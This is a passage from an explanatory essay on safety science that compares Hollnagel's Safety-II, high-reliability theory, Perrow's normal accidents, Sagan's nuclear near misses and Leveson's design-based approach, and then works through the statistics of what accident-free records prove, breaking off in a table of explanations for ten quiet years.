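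The gap can also be expensive. He said in the same interview that health-care managers in Denmark bought a costly records system, believing that doctors would dictate their own notes, and dismissed nearly all the secretaries. The system did not work as promised, and the managers had apparently not understood how much the secretaries did. About two years later, they had to hire many of the secretaries back.

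These cases all favour the staff, but it would be easy to find others in which the rule was right and the staff had drifted into a dangerous habit. The white paper itself attributes many accidents to shortcuts that pile up without adequate supervision. A manager who finds a gap between the rule and the work should therefore look more closely before deciding which of them to change.

Managers have trouble finding the gap because they are far from the work and information reaches them late, through several layers of the organization. Hollnagel usually suggests asking people what they do when information is missing, or how often they change the way they work. He expects franker answers than an accident inquiry would get, since nobody has to defend a mistake.

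### Four abilities

Hollnagel describes an organization that can keep working through both expected and unexpected conditions as having four abilities. He pairs each with questions that its managers can ask in a quiet period:

- **Respond:** For which events does the organization have a response ready, and how many people and how much equipment has it set aside?
- **Monitor:** How many of its indicators give early warning, and how long does it take anyone to interpret them?
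- **Learn:** Does it learn from successes as well as failures, and continuously or only after something happens?
- **Anticipate:** How far ahead does it look, and what risks is it willing to take?

At Cerro Grande, the rule that fresh crews could go only to escaped fires set the threshold for a response too high. Assessing the four abilities might have revealed this weakness before the burn began, because it was present every day.

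Organizations are meant to write their own detailed questions. Staff answering one hospital version say whether they keep a list of events for which they routinely practise action plans, and whether they revise it systematically. An organization can collect these answers without waiting for an accident, but it relies on staff to judge themselves accurately.

### Watching normal flights

American Airlines has tried to make these abilities visible to observers. According to *Trailblazers into Safety-II*, the airline began trying to bring Safety-II into its flight operations in 2018 and set up a Learning and Improvement Team to do it. The first members came from its line operations safety audit, a programme in which trained observers sit in the cockpit on ordinary flights. The airline was therefore already watching flights on which nothing went wrong, but it changed what the observers wrote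 down.

After discussions with Hollnagel, the team developed its own vocabulary, organized under the headings learn, plan, adapt and coordinate. Under each heading it listed "proficiencies", which *Trailblazers into Safety-II* defines as observable signs of performance on the flight deck. Examples in a presentation by American Airlines (2021) include cross-checking the other pilot's actions, asking for help, delegating tasks to even out the workload, and confirming that new information still supports the plan.

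Suppose controllers switch a flight to a different runway ten minutes before landing. The captain keeps flying and asks the first officer to enter the new approach into the flight computer. She checks his entries against the chart, and together they confirm that the new runway is long enough. The aircraft lands on time and the passengers notice nothing. An observer from the team could record a delegated task, a cross-check and a plan that the crew tested against new information, while an auditor interested mainly in errors would have little to write.

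By early 2021 the team had made 96 such flight observations and held semi-structured interviews, which it called learning sessions. It analysed how common each behaviour was, in which phase of flight it occurred, whether the captain or the first officer was responsible, and which abilities tended to occur together. This kind of detail is worth collecting because pilots contribute to safety far more often through everyday actions than through occasional "heroic saves", according to *The Contribution of Pilots to Resilience in Normal Operations. Part II*, a study in NASA's report archive.

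An airline can learn what its pilots do from such records, but it can't easily learn which actions matter. With one accident in 500,000 flights, 96 observations will almost certainly include none, and if every crew cross-checks, the airline has no crews that don't to compare them with. It would need an outcome that varies between normal flights, such as whether the aircraft was at the right speed and height shortly before landing. Observation alone also can't establish whether Safety-II programmes have reduced harm.

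### What Hollnagel adds to the high-reliability view

Much of this resembles what the Berkeley researchers were already doing when they listened to crews on a carrier deck correct one another. In *Issues in safety science* (2014), Andrew Hopkins found it hard to see how resilience engineering, the field that produced Safety-II, goes beyond high-reliability theory.

Weick and Sutcliffe tell people to be preoccupied with failure, while Hollnagel tells them to look for what goes right. Sutcliffe and Weick replied in 2013 that the two don't conflict if safety is a dynamic non-event. That is a reasonable answer for the people doing the work. A controller who adjusts well must have noticed that two aircraft were getting too close, so she is attending to a possible failure while making something go right.

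The difference is larger for researchers. If Hollnagel is right that success and failure have the same source, researchers can learn from almost any workplace, including a mediocre one, and don't need to seek out exceptional organizations as the Berkeley group did.

The two schools also differ over variability. Operators in many high-reliability organizations stay within previously analysed conditions, often by following procedures strictly. Writers in Hollnagel's tradition more often recommend a wider range of responses, to match the range of conditions people face. Each approach seems to suit a different kind of work. A reactor crew that meets something unfamiliar can usually shut the reactor down, but an emergency department can't turn away patients with unfamiliar symptoms.

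Hollnagel's approach still depends on knowledge of failure. Haavik and colleagues observe that anyone studying normal work has to decide which parts are relevant to safety, and that past accidents are an obvious guide. An organization may also succeed against one danger while failing against another. They cite a 1989 comparison in which Dutch railways had an exemplary safety record for passengers and a dire one for track workers. An observer who spent a month on the trains could have described much work going right and missed the deaths among track workers.

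In his 2014 book, Hollnagel calls Safety-I and Safety-II "complementary views of safety", and the white paper recommends combining them. Most accidents are simple enough for find and fix, according to the white paper, but a growing number are not. Managers should also "remain sensitive to the possibility of failure", which is close to Weick and Sutcliffe's first principle.

The concession limits his claim that success and failure have the same source, because a cracked pipe is different from a sound one. Managers also have to work out which kind of accident they are facing, and the white paper gives no rule for doing so. A sensible rule might be to look for a broken part first, and to study the ordinary work if investigators can't find one or if the same accident keeps happening after each repair.

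## Two rival views: accidents built into systems, and safety built in by design

Weick and Hollnagel give people's adjustments most of the credit when nothing goes wrong. Perrow gave them much less, because he thought some technologies will eventually have a serious accident however skilfully people adjust. Leveson, who teaches at MIT, thinks engineers can prevent most accidents, mainly by designing systems that don't depend on somebody making the right correction in time.

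### Three Mile Island

Perrow developed his theory from the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979.

The reactor heated water under high pressure, and that water passed its heat to a second circuit, which made steam for the turbine. Before dawn, the pumps feeding the second circuit stopped. Backup pumps started, but someone had left valves closed in their pipes, so no water got through. Pressure in the reactor rose and a relief valve opened, as it should have, but then stuck open. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, because it showed only whether the signal to close had been sent.

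Water needed to cool the core was escaping. An emergency system injected more, and the water level reading rose in the pressurizer, a tank that keeps the pressure steady, even though pressure in the core was falling. The operators had learned to fear filling that tank completely, so they cut back the emergency water, which made the accident much worse.

More than half the core melted. According to Perrow's *Accidents, Normal*, all of it might have melted if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not seen what was wrong. Perrow counts four failures, three of which had happened before. The operators could easily have handled any one of them if it had occurred by itself.

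Perrow attributes the accident to two properties of the plant. One is interactive complexity, meaning that parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned and operators can't easily see or understand. The pressurizer reading was accurate, but it misled people who didn't know about the open valve. The other is tight coupling, meaning that each step follows quickly from the last, in a fixed order, with little slack. The operators could not pause the reactor while they worked out what the readings meant.

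Systems can have either property without the other:

| | Loosely coupled | Tightly coupled |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple interactions** | Assembly line | Dam |
| **Complex interactions** | University | Nuclear plant |

When a dam fails, engineers can usually see why, even if they can't stop the water. In a university, events often combine in odd ways, but staff can find a substitute for an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision next term. A nuclear plant can fail in a way that its operators don't understand and that leaves them almost no time to work out what is happening.

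Perrow calls an accident normal when it arises from a system's complexity and tight coupling and designers cannot fully rule it out. Normal accidents can still be rare. A plant might run for its whole life without one, even though one was possible every day.

### Why diligence may not be enough

Eighteen months before Three Mile Island, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators also cut back the emergency water. The plant was running at about nine per cent of capacity, and they found the fault before it damaged the core. According to Perrow's *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built the reactors at both plants, then wrote a memo proposing a warning to every plant with this equipment. His superiors backed the proposal and sent it to the customer service division, which didn't answer for months. When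 a colleague asked the responsible manager about it at the water cooler, the manager said something like "it's okay, no problem" and hurried off to a meeting, leaving the colleague unsure which problem he meant. The company sent out the warning only after Three Mile Island.

Weick and Sutcliffe would presumably see this as a clear example of people ignoring a weak signal. Perrow thinks everyone at the company did what they were supposed to do, and the memo had a lower priority than other safety work. American nuclear plants sent the regulator about 2,000 reports of significant events a year, and the regulator had no reasonable system for analysing them. Even if the warning had reached the operators, they would have had to remember it among hundreds of others and recognize within minutes that this was the accident it described. In Perrow's view, the signals that precede a normal accident make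 sense as warnings only after it has happened.

This is a serious objection to the advice to respond strongly to weak signals, since people who respond strongly to 2,000 signals a year will have little time for anything else. But the Davis-Besse memo is a poor example of a signal that made sense only in hindsight, because it described the exact mistake and the remedy was a letter to a handful of utilities. Perrow could answer that some other combination of faults would eventually have caused an accident, which may be true but is much harder to check.

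Perrow's other argument against diligence is that systems with both tight coupling and complex interactions need central and local control at once, and he doubts that an organization can provide both. Tight coupling calls for central control because events move fast and only the people at the top can see the whole system. Complex interactions call for local control because the people closest to a strange failure are the most likely to understand it. The Berkeley researchers thought they had seen both kinds of control on aircraft carriers, where authority moved to whoever knew most when the pace increased. Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, describes the high-reliability answer a little differently, saying that leaders settle the basis for decisions centrally, through training and shared priorities, so that they can safely leave the decisions themselves to others.

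At Three Mile Island, however, the shared training was part of the problem. The operators cut back the water because they had been trained to, and the plant's designers hadn't imagined the conditions in which that was wrong. Local authority would not have helped, because the operators all misunderstood the reactor in the same way.

Perrow concluded that society should redesign, shrink or abandon the systems that could kill hundreds of people at once. In 1981 he expected another sixteen or so serious nuclear accidents or near accidents in the United States over the next five years. "Near accidents" is too loose a category to test that forecast fairly, but no American commercial reactor had another partial meltdown in the following four decades. He may therefore have underrated the improvements in training and equipment that he had dismissed as useful but minor.

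Perrow also claimed less for his theory than people often suppose. He judged that the Bhopal gas leak, the Chernobyl explosion, the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* were not normal accidents, because in each case designers, managers and workers had made large mistakes that they could have avoided. He thought failures of single components were far more common than normal accidents, so he agreed that trying harder would help with most accidents. He blamed these component failures largely on pressure to produce, on investigators with an interest in the outcome, and on companies' ability to pass the cost of accidents to the public.

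Bhopal also led him to point out that an uneventful record can result from luck. The US government calculated that 17 times in 20 years, American chemical plants had released gas that could have caused a similar catastrophe. Each time, another condition for mass death was missing, such as a dense population nearby in the path of the gas. When a plant in West Virginia had a leak like Bhopal's, about 100 people needed hospital treatment. Safety inspectors had declared the plant very safe shortly before, and afterwards they called it an accident waiting to happen. The 17 releases were non-events mainly because of where and when they happened, not because of skilled adjustment or good design.

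### Near misses with nuclear weapons

Sagan tested the two theories on the American nuclear arsenal, a case that should have favoured the optimists. Avoiding an accident had the highest political priority, money was plentiful, and the people in charge of the weapons were disciplined and intensively trained. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he used formerly classified archives to reconstruct what his publisher, Princeton University Press, calls a hidden history of "close calls".

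One of them happened around midnight on 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. A guard at a military base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a black bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the alarm for sabotage. The alarm also sounded at other bases, but at Volk Field in Wisconsin a wiring mistake set off the signal for nuclear war instead. According to NTI's *When a Bear Almost Set off WWIII*, pilots there boarded aircraft loaded with nuclear weapons, and a commander who had realized the error drove onto the runway to stop them from taking off.

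Each aircraft carried a single pilot. In Racket's *The Duluth, Minnesota, Bear That Could've Started Nuclear War*, Sagan says that only the pilot's determination and training prevented the weapon's use.

Three days later, operators at an American radar station were running a test tape that simulated a missile attack when a satellite appeared near Cuba. They reported a real attack, and the mistake became clear only when no explosion followed. The test and the satellite were both harmless, but nobody had considered what would happen if they coincided. This is interactive complexity, as at Three Mile Island. In both nuclear cases, the trouble also came from equipment meant to protect the country. Sagan later argued that backups and safety devices can do more harm than good because they add new ways for a system to go wrong.

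He concluded that luck and individual common sense had prevented disaster more than the system had. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, reply that a reader could equally take his cases as evidence of "how robust and well defended the system really is". If the commander at Volk Field was on the runway because he was following a check that would have worked on most nights, the base still had a reliable defence. If he happened to learn of the mistake just in time, the base had no defences left and was saved by luck. Either way, the official record would show no accidental nuclear explosion.

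The official record may also leave things out. Sagan found that groups within the military put their own interests ahead of safety, so people often failed to learn from accidents or learned the wrong lesson. Perrow saw something similar in companies. Two months after Three Mile Island, Babcock & Wilcox told a press conference that a single valve had failed and the operators had not followed the correct procedures. Such an explanation lets an owner fix the valve, retrain the operators and keep the plant. Sagan's cases came to light because he pursued classified files decades later. Until then, anyone judging the arsenal from public information would have thought it safer than it was.

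Perrow also pointed out that investigators who find two suspicious conditions after an accident rarely look for plants that had both conditions and no accident. Hollnagel makes the same criticism of investigations into mislabelled blood samples. Perrow draws the more pessimistic conclusion that investigators may fix both conditions and leave the real cause in place.

### La Porte and Rochlin's reply

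Sagan presented the Berkeley group's theory and Perrow's as rivals, one optimistic and the other pessimistic, and sided with Perrow. In the exchange that followed in the *Journal of Contingencies and Crisis Management* in 1994, La Porte and Rochlin replied that the two theories address different questions. Perrow wanted to know why some systems must eventually fail, while the Berkeley group wanted to know how a few organizations that could be expected to fail often were failing so rarely.

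The group's history supports this. In *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations*, Bourrier (2011) recalls that Perrow and La Porte had both served on a special commission after Three Mile Island, and that the Berkeley researchers began from Perrow's analysis and expected the organizations they studied to break down sooner or later. They never set out to sort a large sample of organizations into reliable and unreliable ones. Rochlin would have preferred the name "reliability-seeking", because "high-reliability" implied that the organizations had met some fixed standard, and he meant to describe how they handled a difficult technology from day to day. He also wrote that "making things work better" was not the purpose of their research.

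La Porte and Rochlin's reply fairly describes what they did. It is less useful to people who now recommend the five principles to hospitals and oil companies, because their clients want to know whether the principles will prevent accidents. Perrow did answer that question for the class of accidents he described. He maintained that they would happen whether or not an organization followed high-reliability practices.

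Both sides' claims are hard to refute. Thirty years without an accident don't contradict someone who thinks one will come eventually. Similarly, high-reliability researchers can decide after a disaster that the organization was never highly reliable. This did not happen with NASA, which the Berkeley group had never counted as a high-reliability organization, but the definition allows it. Haavik describes the debate as having gone through "a deadlock to a dead end".

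### Leveson's criticism of both theories

Leveson and colleagues think the debate stalled because neither side looked closely enough at how engineers design particular systems.

Perrow's chart places whole industries according to their complexity and coupling. If the chart were right, the industries he considered complex and tightly coupled would have the worst safety records. He put aircraft in that group, yet commercial flying is remarkably safe. Mining is low on the chart but has always been dangerous. The mismatch arises partly because the chart ignores how much a system can harm people when it fails. A bakery and an oil refinery both transform materials, but the refinery holds far more that can explode.

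Perrow admitted in a footnote that he might have worked backwards, inferring that a system was loosely coupled because it had few accidents. If so, the chart can't explain why the system had few accidents. In a 1999 study, Wolf and Berniker tried to avoid this circularity by measuring complexity and coupling directly in chemical plants, and Perrow reports that the results supported his theory.

Leveson and colleagues also disagree with the Berkeley group, which used air traffic control as one of its main examples of a complex, tightly coupled system with hardly any accidents. They argue that it is safe because its designers deliberately made it loosely coupled. The designers divided the sky into sectors that interact only at limited points, such as when one controller hands an aircraft to the next, and they kept aircraft well apart. Even on a carrier, at least in peacetime, the crew can usually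 delay a landing or divert an aircraft.

If this is right, the Berkeley group's best-known successes don't contradict Perrow, who also thought that rules for separating aircraft had loosened the coupling in air traffic control. Those successes do show that people can move a system to a safer part of his chart. The controllers' adjustments are still necessary, but they work because an earlier decision about spacing gave controllers time to make them.

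Leveson and colleagues agree with Perrow about the limits of redundancy. A spare part doesn't help if whatever disables the original also disables the spare, as happened with the seals on *Challenger*. But they call redundancy one of the least effective and most expensive ways to make something safe, so its failures don't prove that accidents are inevitable. Engineers can often remove the danger instead, which sometimes makes the system simpler.

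Leveson and Perrow disagree less than their tone suggests, since Perrow also recommended redesign. He mentions Canadian reactors that were reportedly safer and more forgiving than American ones but much less efficient. Leveson and colleagues concede that simple, loosely coupled designs are often less efficient. Perrow's main doubt was whether the owners of dangerous systems would accept lower efficiency, and an engineer can't settle that by showing that a safer design exists.

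### Designing the hazard out

Leveson calls her approach Safety-III. It extends system safety engineering, the practice of identifying hazards and designing technology, work and management to eliminate or control them. In *Safety III*, she defines safety as freedom from losses that the people affected consider unacceptable.

Her best example is a hospital patient who is connected to several tubes, for drugs, oxygen and liquid food. If all the tubes have the same connector, a tired nurse can attach one to the wrong line, and the mistake may kill the patient. Leveson ranks the possible remedies:

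1. **Eliminate the hazard.** Manufacturers give each kind of tube a different connector, so that the wrong ones won't fit together. Aircraft builders did this with wiring.
2. **Make the hazard less likely.** If different connectors would cost too much, the hospital can have staff follow a policy for checking tubes, which will prevent some wrong connections but probably not all.
3. **Limit the harm.** Staff need a way to notice a wrong connection and undo it before it injures the patient.

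She prefers the remedies in that order, but usually recommends both preventing the mistake and making it reversible. Universal connectors are cheaper to buy, but they may cost more in the long run once the hospital counts the injuries that its checking policy failed to prevent.

The example shows a limit of Weick's idea. With universal connectors, each correct connection is a small dynamic non-event, because a patient stays safe only if somebody pays attention. Connectors that don't fit each other also keep the patient safe, but without requiring anyone's attention. Most patients would rather be in a hospital with these connectors, even though an observer looking for reliability would find more to admire in one with universal connectors, where nurses keep catching one another's mistakes.

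Design has to start from a list of hazards, and engineers can leave one off. Leveson's answer is hazard analysis, in which specialists work out how each dangerous state could arise, including under the worst conditions, before anyone is hurt. Staff then monitor the system in use to check that the designers' assumptions still hold. This monitoring looks much like the work Weick described, so Leveson's approach reduces the need for constant attention but doesn't remove it.

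People can also skip protections that designers provide. Leveson describes outpatient surgery units that introduced checklists, mandatory staffing ratios and a pause before each procedure. Doctors and nurses under pressure to treat more patients often waive them because they take time. A connector that doesn't fit is harder to bypass than a checklist, which is one reason to try eliminating a hazard first.

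She doesn't want to remove people from the system, because she thinks engineers keep them there to handle events that nobody foresaw. People can do this only if they can tell that something is wrong, find out the state of the system in time, and do something about it. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, the tsunami flooded the basement that held the electrical equipment the operators needed, and they lost both their instruments and their means of control. The operators were well trained and tried hard, but someone had chosen the location of the equipment long before.

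*Safe by design* (2020), a Surfing Complexity blog post written during a workshop on Leveson's methods, summarizes her view as saying that accidents always result from design errors. That claim can become as hard to refute as Perrow's theory, because after any accident somebody can think of a design that would have prevented it. The assumption is useful to an engineer starting work on a new system, but using it to explain a past accident can make a choice look careless when nobody at the time had reason to question it.

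### Reliability, success and overconfidence

Leveson accuses high-reliability researchers of confusing safety with reliability, a charge she had also made in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011). Suppose someone in an empty desert points a gun away from himself and pulls the trigger. The gun fires, so it is reliable, and nobody is in danger. If he does the same in a crowded shopping mall, the gun is just as reliable, but firing it is very unsafe. Safety depends on the surroundings, so nobody can establish it by testing the gun.

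A hospital can likewise carry out a procedure perfectly every time and still harm patients because the procedure no longer suits them. The distinction between reliability and safety is sound, but it does little to weaken the Berkeley group's fieldwork, because a carrier crew that reliably recovers its aircraft also keeps the pilots alive.

She is especially wary of learning from success. When nothing goes wrong for a long time, people tend to believe that the risk has fallen, even though it may be unchanged, and they may then take more risks. Operators used the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, hundreds of times before a patient received a massive overdose. A design flaw caused harm only after the operators had gradually changed how they worked. Each uneventful treatment had given the staff another reason to trust the machine without revealing the flaw.

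Leveson borrows the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen's explanation that people drift towards the boundary of safe behaviour as they search for efficiency. They usually find out where the boundary is only by crossing it, and even then they may not notice, because crossing it doesn't always cause an accident. Someone who skips a step to save time and has no accident may conclude that the step is unnecessary.

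This is close to Reason's remark that people don't know where the edge is until they fall over it. It also gives Leveson a reason to prefer hazard analysis to studying accidents or successes. An engineer can calculate the distance a car needs to stop on a wet road at 100 miles an hour without waiting for one to crash or watching thousands of drivers who never go that fast.

### The Texas City and Deepwater Horizon claim

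Leveson's most damaging charge against high-reliability theory is that organizations that followed its principles "religiously" had some of the worst accidents of the past 30 years. She cites inquiries into two accidents involving the oil company BP: the 2005 explosion at its Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people, and the 2010 blowout on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, which killed 11. She doesn't say which principles the organizations had adopted or how they followed them.

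The inquiries don't fit the charge well. After Texas City, a panel led by former secretary of state James Baker reviewed BP's American refineries. It found that the company had taken falling personal injury rates as a sign that its industrial processes were safe. It also found that some refineries, including Texas City, lacked the trust and open communication that would have helped workers raise problems. The national commission on Deepwater Horizon reported that the crew had explained away the results of a critical pressure test a few hours before the blowout, and it traced most of the mistakes to a failure of management. Managers were visiting the rig that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without a lost-time injury.

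According to the inquiries, people at BP and its contractors did roughly the opposite of what Weick and Sutcliffe recommend. Leveson may mean that the organizations endorsed the principles and trained staff in them. That would be a good reason to distrust programmes labelled high-reliability, but it wouldn't show that the practices failed where people carried them out. Two disasters also can't show whether organizations with such programmes have accidents more or less often than similar ones without them.

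Both cases are better evidence for her warning about success. She also cites research from 1976 on rewarding the groups with the fewest accidents and incidents to improve safety. Staff hid minor events, so reported incidents fell, but serious accidents increased because no one investigated what had been hidden. A long run without recorded injuries can result from such rewards as well as from careful work.

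### Does her criticism reach Hollnagel?

Leveson criticizes Safety-II even more harshly than high-reliability theory. In the 2020 version of *Safety III*, she called Safety-I a straw man and Safety-II a large step backwards. Some but not all of her objections are valid against what Hollnagel wrote.

Leveson complains that "things going right" is too vague to manage. A chemical plant can meet its daily quota, which is something going right, while releasing more poison into the surrounding area, so more success of one kind doesn't guarantee less harm. Hollnagel could reply that he counts acceptable outcomes, and that a day with a toxic leak isn't acceptable. But somebody would still have to list the hazards by deciding in advance which leaks matter and how large they can be. The Dutch railways, where passengers were safe but track workers were in danger, needed the same kind of list. Leveson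 seems right on this point, and Hollnagel's definition also depends on identifying hazards, which hers requires explicitly.

Leveson's claim that nobody ever practised Safety-I is less convincing. She points out that hospitals don't wait for an outbreak before they sterilize instruments, and that engineers have looked for hazards in advance for at least a century. But Hollnagel's description of Safety-I, which she reprints, covers responding when something happens or when somebody has identified an unacceptable risk. Responding to an identified risk can include a good deal of prevention. Haavik notes that hardly anyone outside Hollnagel's circle uses the label Safety-I, which leaves Safety-II without an opponent who accepts that label. Leveson, too, attacks Safety-II while denying that she or anyone else belongs to Safety-I.

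She also finds it hard to see what Hollnagel means when he says that things happen in the same way whatever the outcome. Forgetting to turn off a tap can flood a kitchen, she writes, but it won't give anyone a flat tyre. Yet one of her own examples illustrates his point well. A nurse prepared a patient for surgery without giving a certain drug. She had always done the same in similar cases, and it had never mattered, but this operation was a new kind that required the drug. Nobody had told her, the doctor was confused about who was responsible, and she couldn't easily check in the electronic record. The patient was harmed because the nurse did what had always worked before.

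That is almost exactly Hollnagel's point that success and failure have the same source, but it is also a problem for his method. An observer watching the nurse's earlier patients would have recorded good outcomes and seen no reason to worry. To find the danger, someone had to ask what the new operation required and whether the old routine would provide it. A hazard analysis begins with questions of this kind. The investigators who eventually found the causes, after the third such case, used Leveson's methods.

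Leveson goes too far in the other direction when she says that investigators already know how things usually go right. They know why brakes stop a car, because engineers designed them to, but they often don't know how people do their jobs, as Hollnagel's cases of the mislabelled blood samples and the dismissed Danish secretaries show. Leveson's methods need an accurate description of the work as much as Hollnagel's do, and asking people how they really do it, as he does, is a good way to get one.

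Hollnagel does not seem to have answered her in print. Others have described the two views in terms that avoid some of her objections. Provan, Woods and colleagues, in *Safety II professionals*, describe Safety-I as managing safety through centralized control and Safety-II as managing it through "guided adaptability". Both are ways of running an organization, so neither requires anyone to count things going right. *What Safety-II Isn't*, by someone who worked on the idea, presents the pair as two ways of looking at safety. Lawton (2018), in *It Ain't What You Do (But the Way That You Do It)*, defends Safety-I from within health care. She argues that hospitals have often applied it badly, without the attention to whole systems that its founders intended, and that this is no reason to dismiss it.

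Provan and colleagues turn much of the quarrel into a practical question of how much to fix in advance and how much to leave to the people on the spot. Air traffic control does both, since controllers must obey a spacing rule but can decide how to keep it. The right balance depends on how well people can foresee the hazards. Hospitals can list the tubes that must never be joined, and for those, connectors that don't fit each other are plainly better than vigilance. But hospitals can't foresee every way a new operation might upset an old routine, so they also need staff who will stop and ask whether anyone has given the drug.

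## What a record without accidents proves

An accident-free record can come from careful work, good design, luck or the absence of any real danger. Sagan concluded that luck largely explained why the nuclear near misses did not become accidents. Statisticians can still use such a record to work out which accident rates are implausible, and the answer depends mainly on how many chances for an accident there were.

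### The rule of three

Suppose a surgeon has performed an operation 300 times and no patient has died. The true death rate could be 1 in 1,000, since 300 survivals in a row would then be unremarkable. It is very unlikely to be 1 in 20, because the chance of 300 survivals would then be about two in ten million.

The rule of three gives a limit between these extremes. If each operation has the same chance *p* of killing the patient, and one result doesn't affect the next, the probability of *n* operations without a death is $(1-p)^n$. By convention, statisticians reject any rate that would give a clean record less than a 5% chance. The highest rate they can't reject therefore satisfies

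$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. When *p* is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The surgeon's 300 operations without a death therefore support a death rate of no more than about 1 in 100. To support a rate below 1 in 10,000, she would need about 30,000 such operations, more than most surgeons perform in a lifetime.

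Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember the rule when they read about complication rates of zero. They credited it to Hanley, who published it with Lippman-Hand in the 1983 article "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?"

By the rule of three, the million clean arresting-engine settings on the USS *Enterprise* mean the rate of losses was probably below three in a million. But a ship with the error rate that the Berkeley researchers estimated for the whole fleet would have a 37% chance of getting through that many settings without a serious error. The clean record shows that the *Enterprise* was very reliable, but not that it was more reliable than the rest of the fleet.

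The limit is easy to mistake for an estimate of the risk. For a surgeon who has done only 30 operations without a death, the limit is about 1 in 10, but that is no reason to expect her to kill a tenth of her patients. A hospital that treated the limit as the risk, to be cautious, might keep an older operation that kills 2% of patients and reject a safer one merely because it was new. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such caution can lead to worse decisions later, and recommends a candid estimate based on everything already known about the risk rather than a conservative one.

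### Proving very low accident rates

Certain airliner systems must average less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examines how anyone could know that a computer system met this standard.

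They first considered an observer who knows only that the system has run for $t_0$ hours without failing. On their assumptions, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After 1,000 accident-free hours, there is an even chance of another 1,000. An even chance of a billion accident-free hours would require first observing a billion of them, which would take about 114,000 years with one machine.

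Other evidence helps less than one might hope. If a company's methods have worked on all *n* of its previous projects, and the observer knows nothing else about them, the expected chance of success on the next is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Ten successes out of ten still leave a one in twelve chance of failure. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that even a good development process combined with long, failure-free testing would leave engineers well short of the confidence they needed. They attributed this to a "paucity of evidence", which better statistical methods couldn't fix.

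They didn't deny that extremely reliable systems exist. The Bell telephone switches in the United States had reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, at least until a large outage on 15 January 1990. But in their view, engineers who built such a system wouldn't know they had succeeded until it had been in use for a very long time.

*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) returned to the subject and argued that the basic message of the earlier work still held. That work had meant that the lowest failure rate anyone could support depends on the system and the evidence, but some readers had taken it to set a fixed limit, such as 1 in 10,000. Faster computers could now simulate far more hours of running, although engineers then had to worry about whether the simulation was realistic.

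Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, did a similar calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. Self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher. The rule of three gives the same number. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the cars did have fatal crashes at the human rate, estimating that rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars.

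Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not show that self-driving cars were safe enough before going on sale. But they thought a few million miles would be enough to assess injury rates, because injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths.

Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in several American cities, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. That is almost exactly the distance in the RAND calculation, but most of those miles were driven after the cars entered service, too late to be used in deciding whether to allow them on the road. Waymo justifies each software release beforehand with a separate safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable.

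### What people knew beforehand

Engineers usually know more about a system than how long it has run. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) revisited the RAND problem with a method that combines this additional knowledge with the driving record.

Suppose that before any road test, engineers are 90% sure that a car is 100 times safer than a human driver, perhaps because it has a simple emergency-stop system that they can check thoroughly. For the other 10%, the method deliberately assumes that the car is only just more dangerous than a human driver, which is the hardest case to detect from miles without a death. The car then needs 69 million miles without a death for the engineers to be 95% sure that it is at least as safe as a human driver. If they were only 10% sure at the start, it needs 476 million.

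A clean record can therefore be convincing if people already had good reason to trust the system, but it is much less convincing otherwise. Leveson could reasonably take this as support for analysing hazards before a system goes into use.

Prior confidence can also be wrong. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) mentions the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases where it was badly wrong. Strigini (2025) gives the example of an assessor who is 90% sure that the chance of a mishap is 1 in 10 million per mission, but thinks it might otherwise be 1 in 100. The overall chance is then about 1 in 1,000, almost entirely because the assessment might be wrong.

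A clean record is useful because operation can expose a large mistake fairly quickly. If the true mishap rate were 1 in 100, a system would have less than a 1% chance of completing 500 missions without a mishap. If it does complete them, the overall chance of a mishap per mission in Strigini's example falls to about 1 in 135,000. Reaching 1 in 10 million this way would take much longer, particularly if the assessor also considers rates between the two extremes.

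Regulators can use this by expanding a system in stages. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) gives aircraft as an example. It assumes about 1,000 test flights before certification, while the Airbus A320 series had already made more than 62 million flights. The tests can't support a prediction for that many flights, but they may support one for a few aircraft over the first six months. If those months go well, they help justify a larger fleet for the next six. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes a way to plan such a roll-out so that the risk stays acceptable at each stage.

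### Three explanations for ten quiet years

A manager deciding whether to keep paying for safety work needs to know both how low the accident rate is and why it is low.

Imagine a chemical plant that has employed a safety team for ten years and has had no serious accident. The manager considers three explanations and, having no other information, thinks them equally likely:

| Explanation | Yearly accident chance with the team | Yearly chance without the team | Probability of ten quiet years | Probability of the explanation afterwards |
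|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A:** the danger is negligible | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.990 | 49% |
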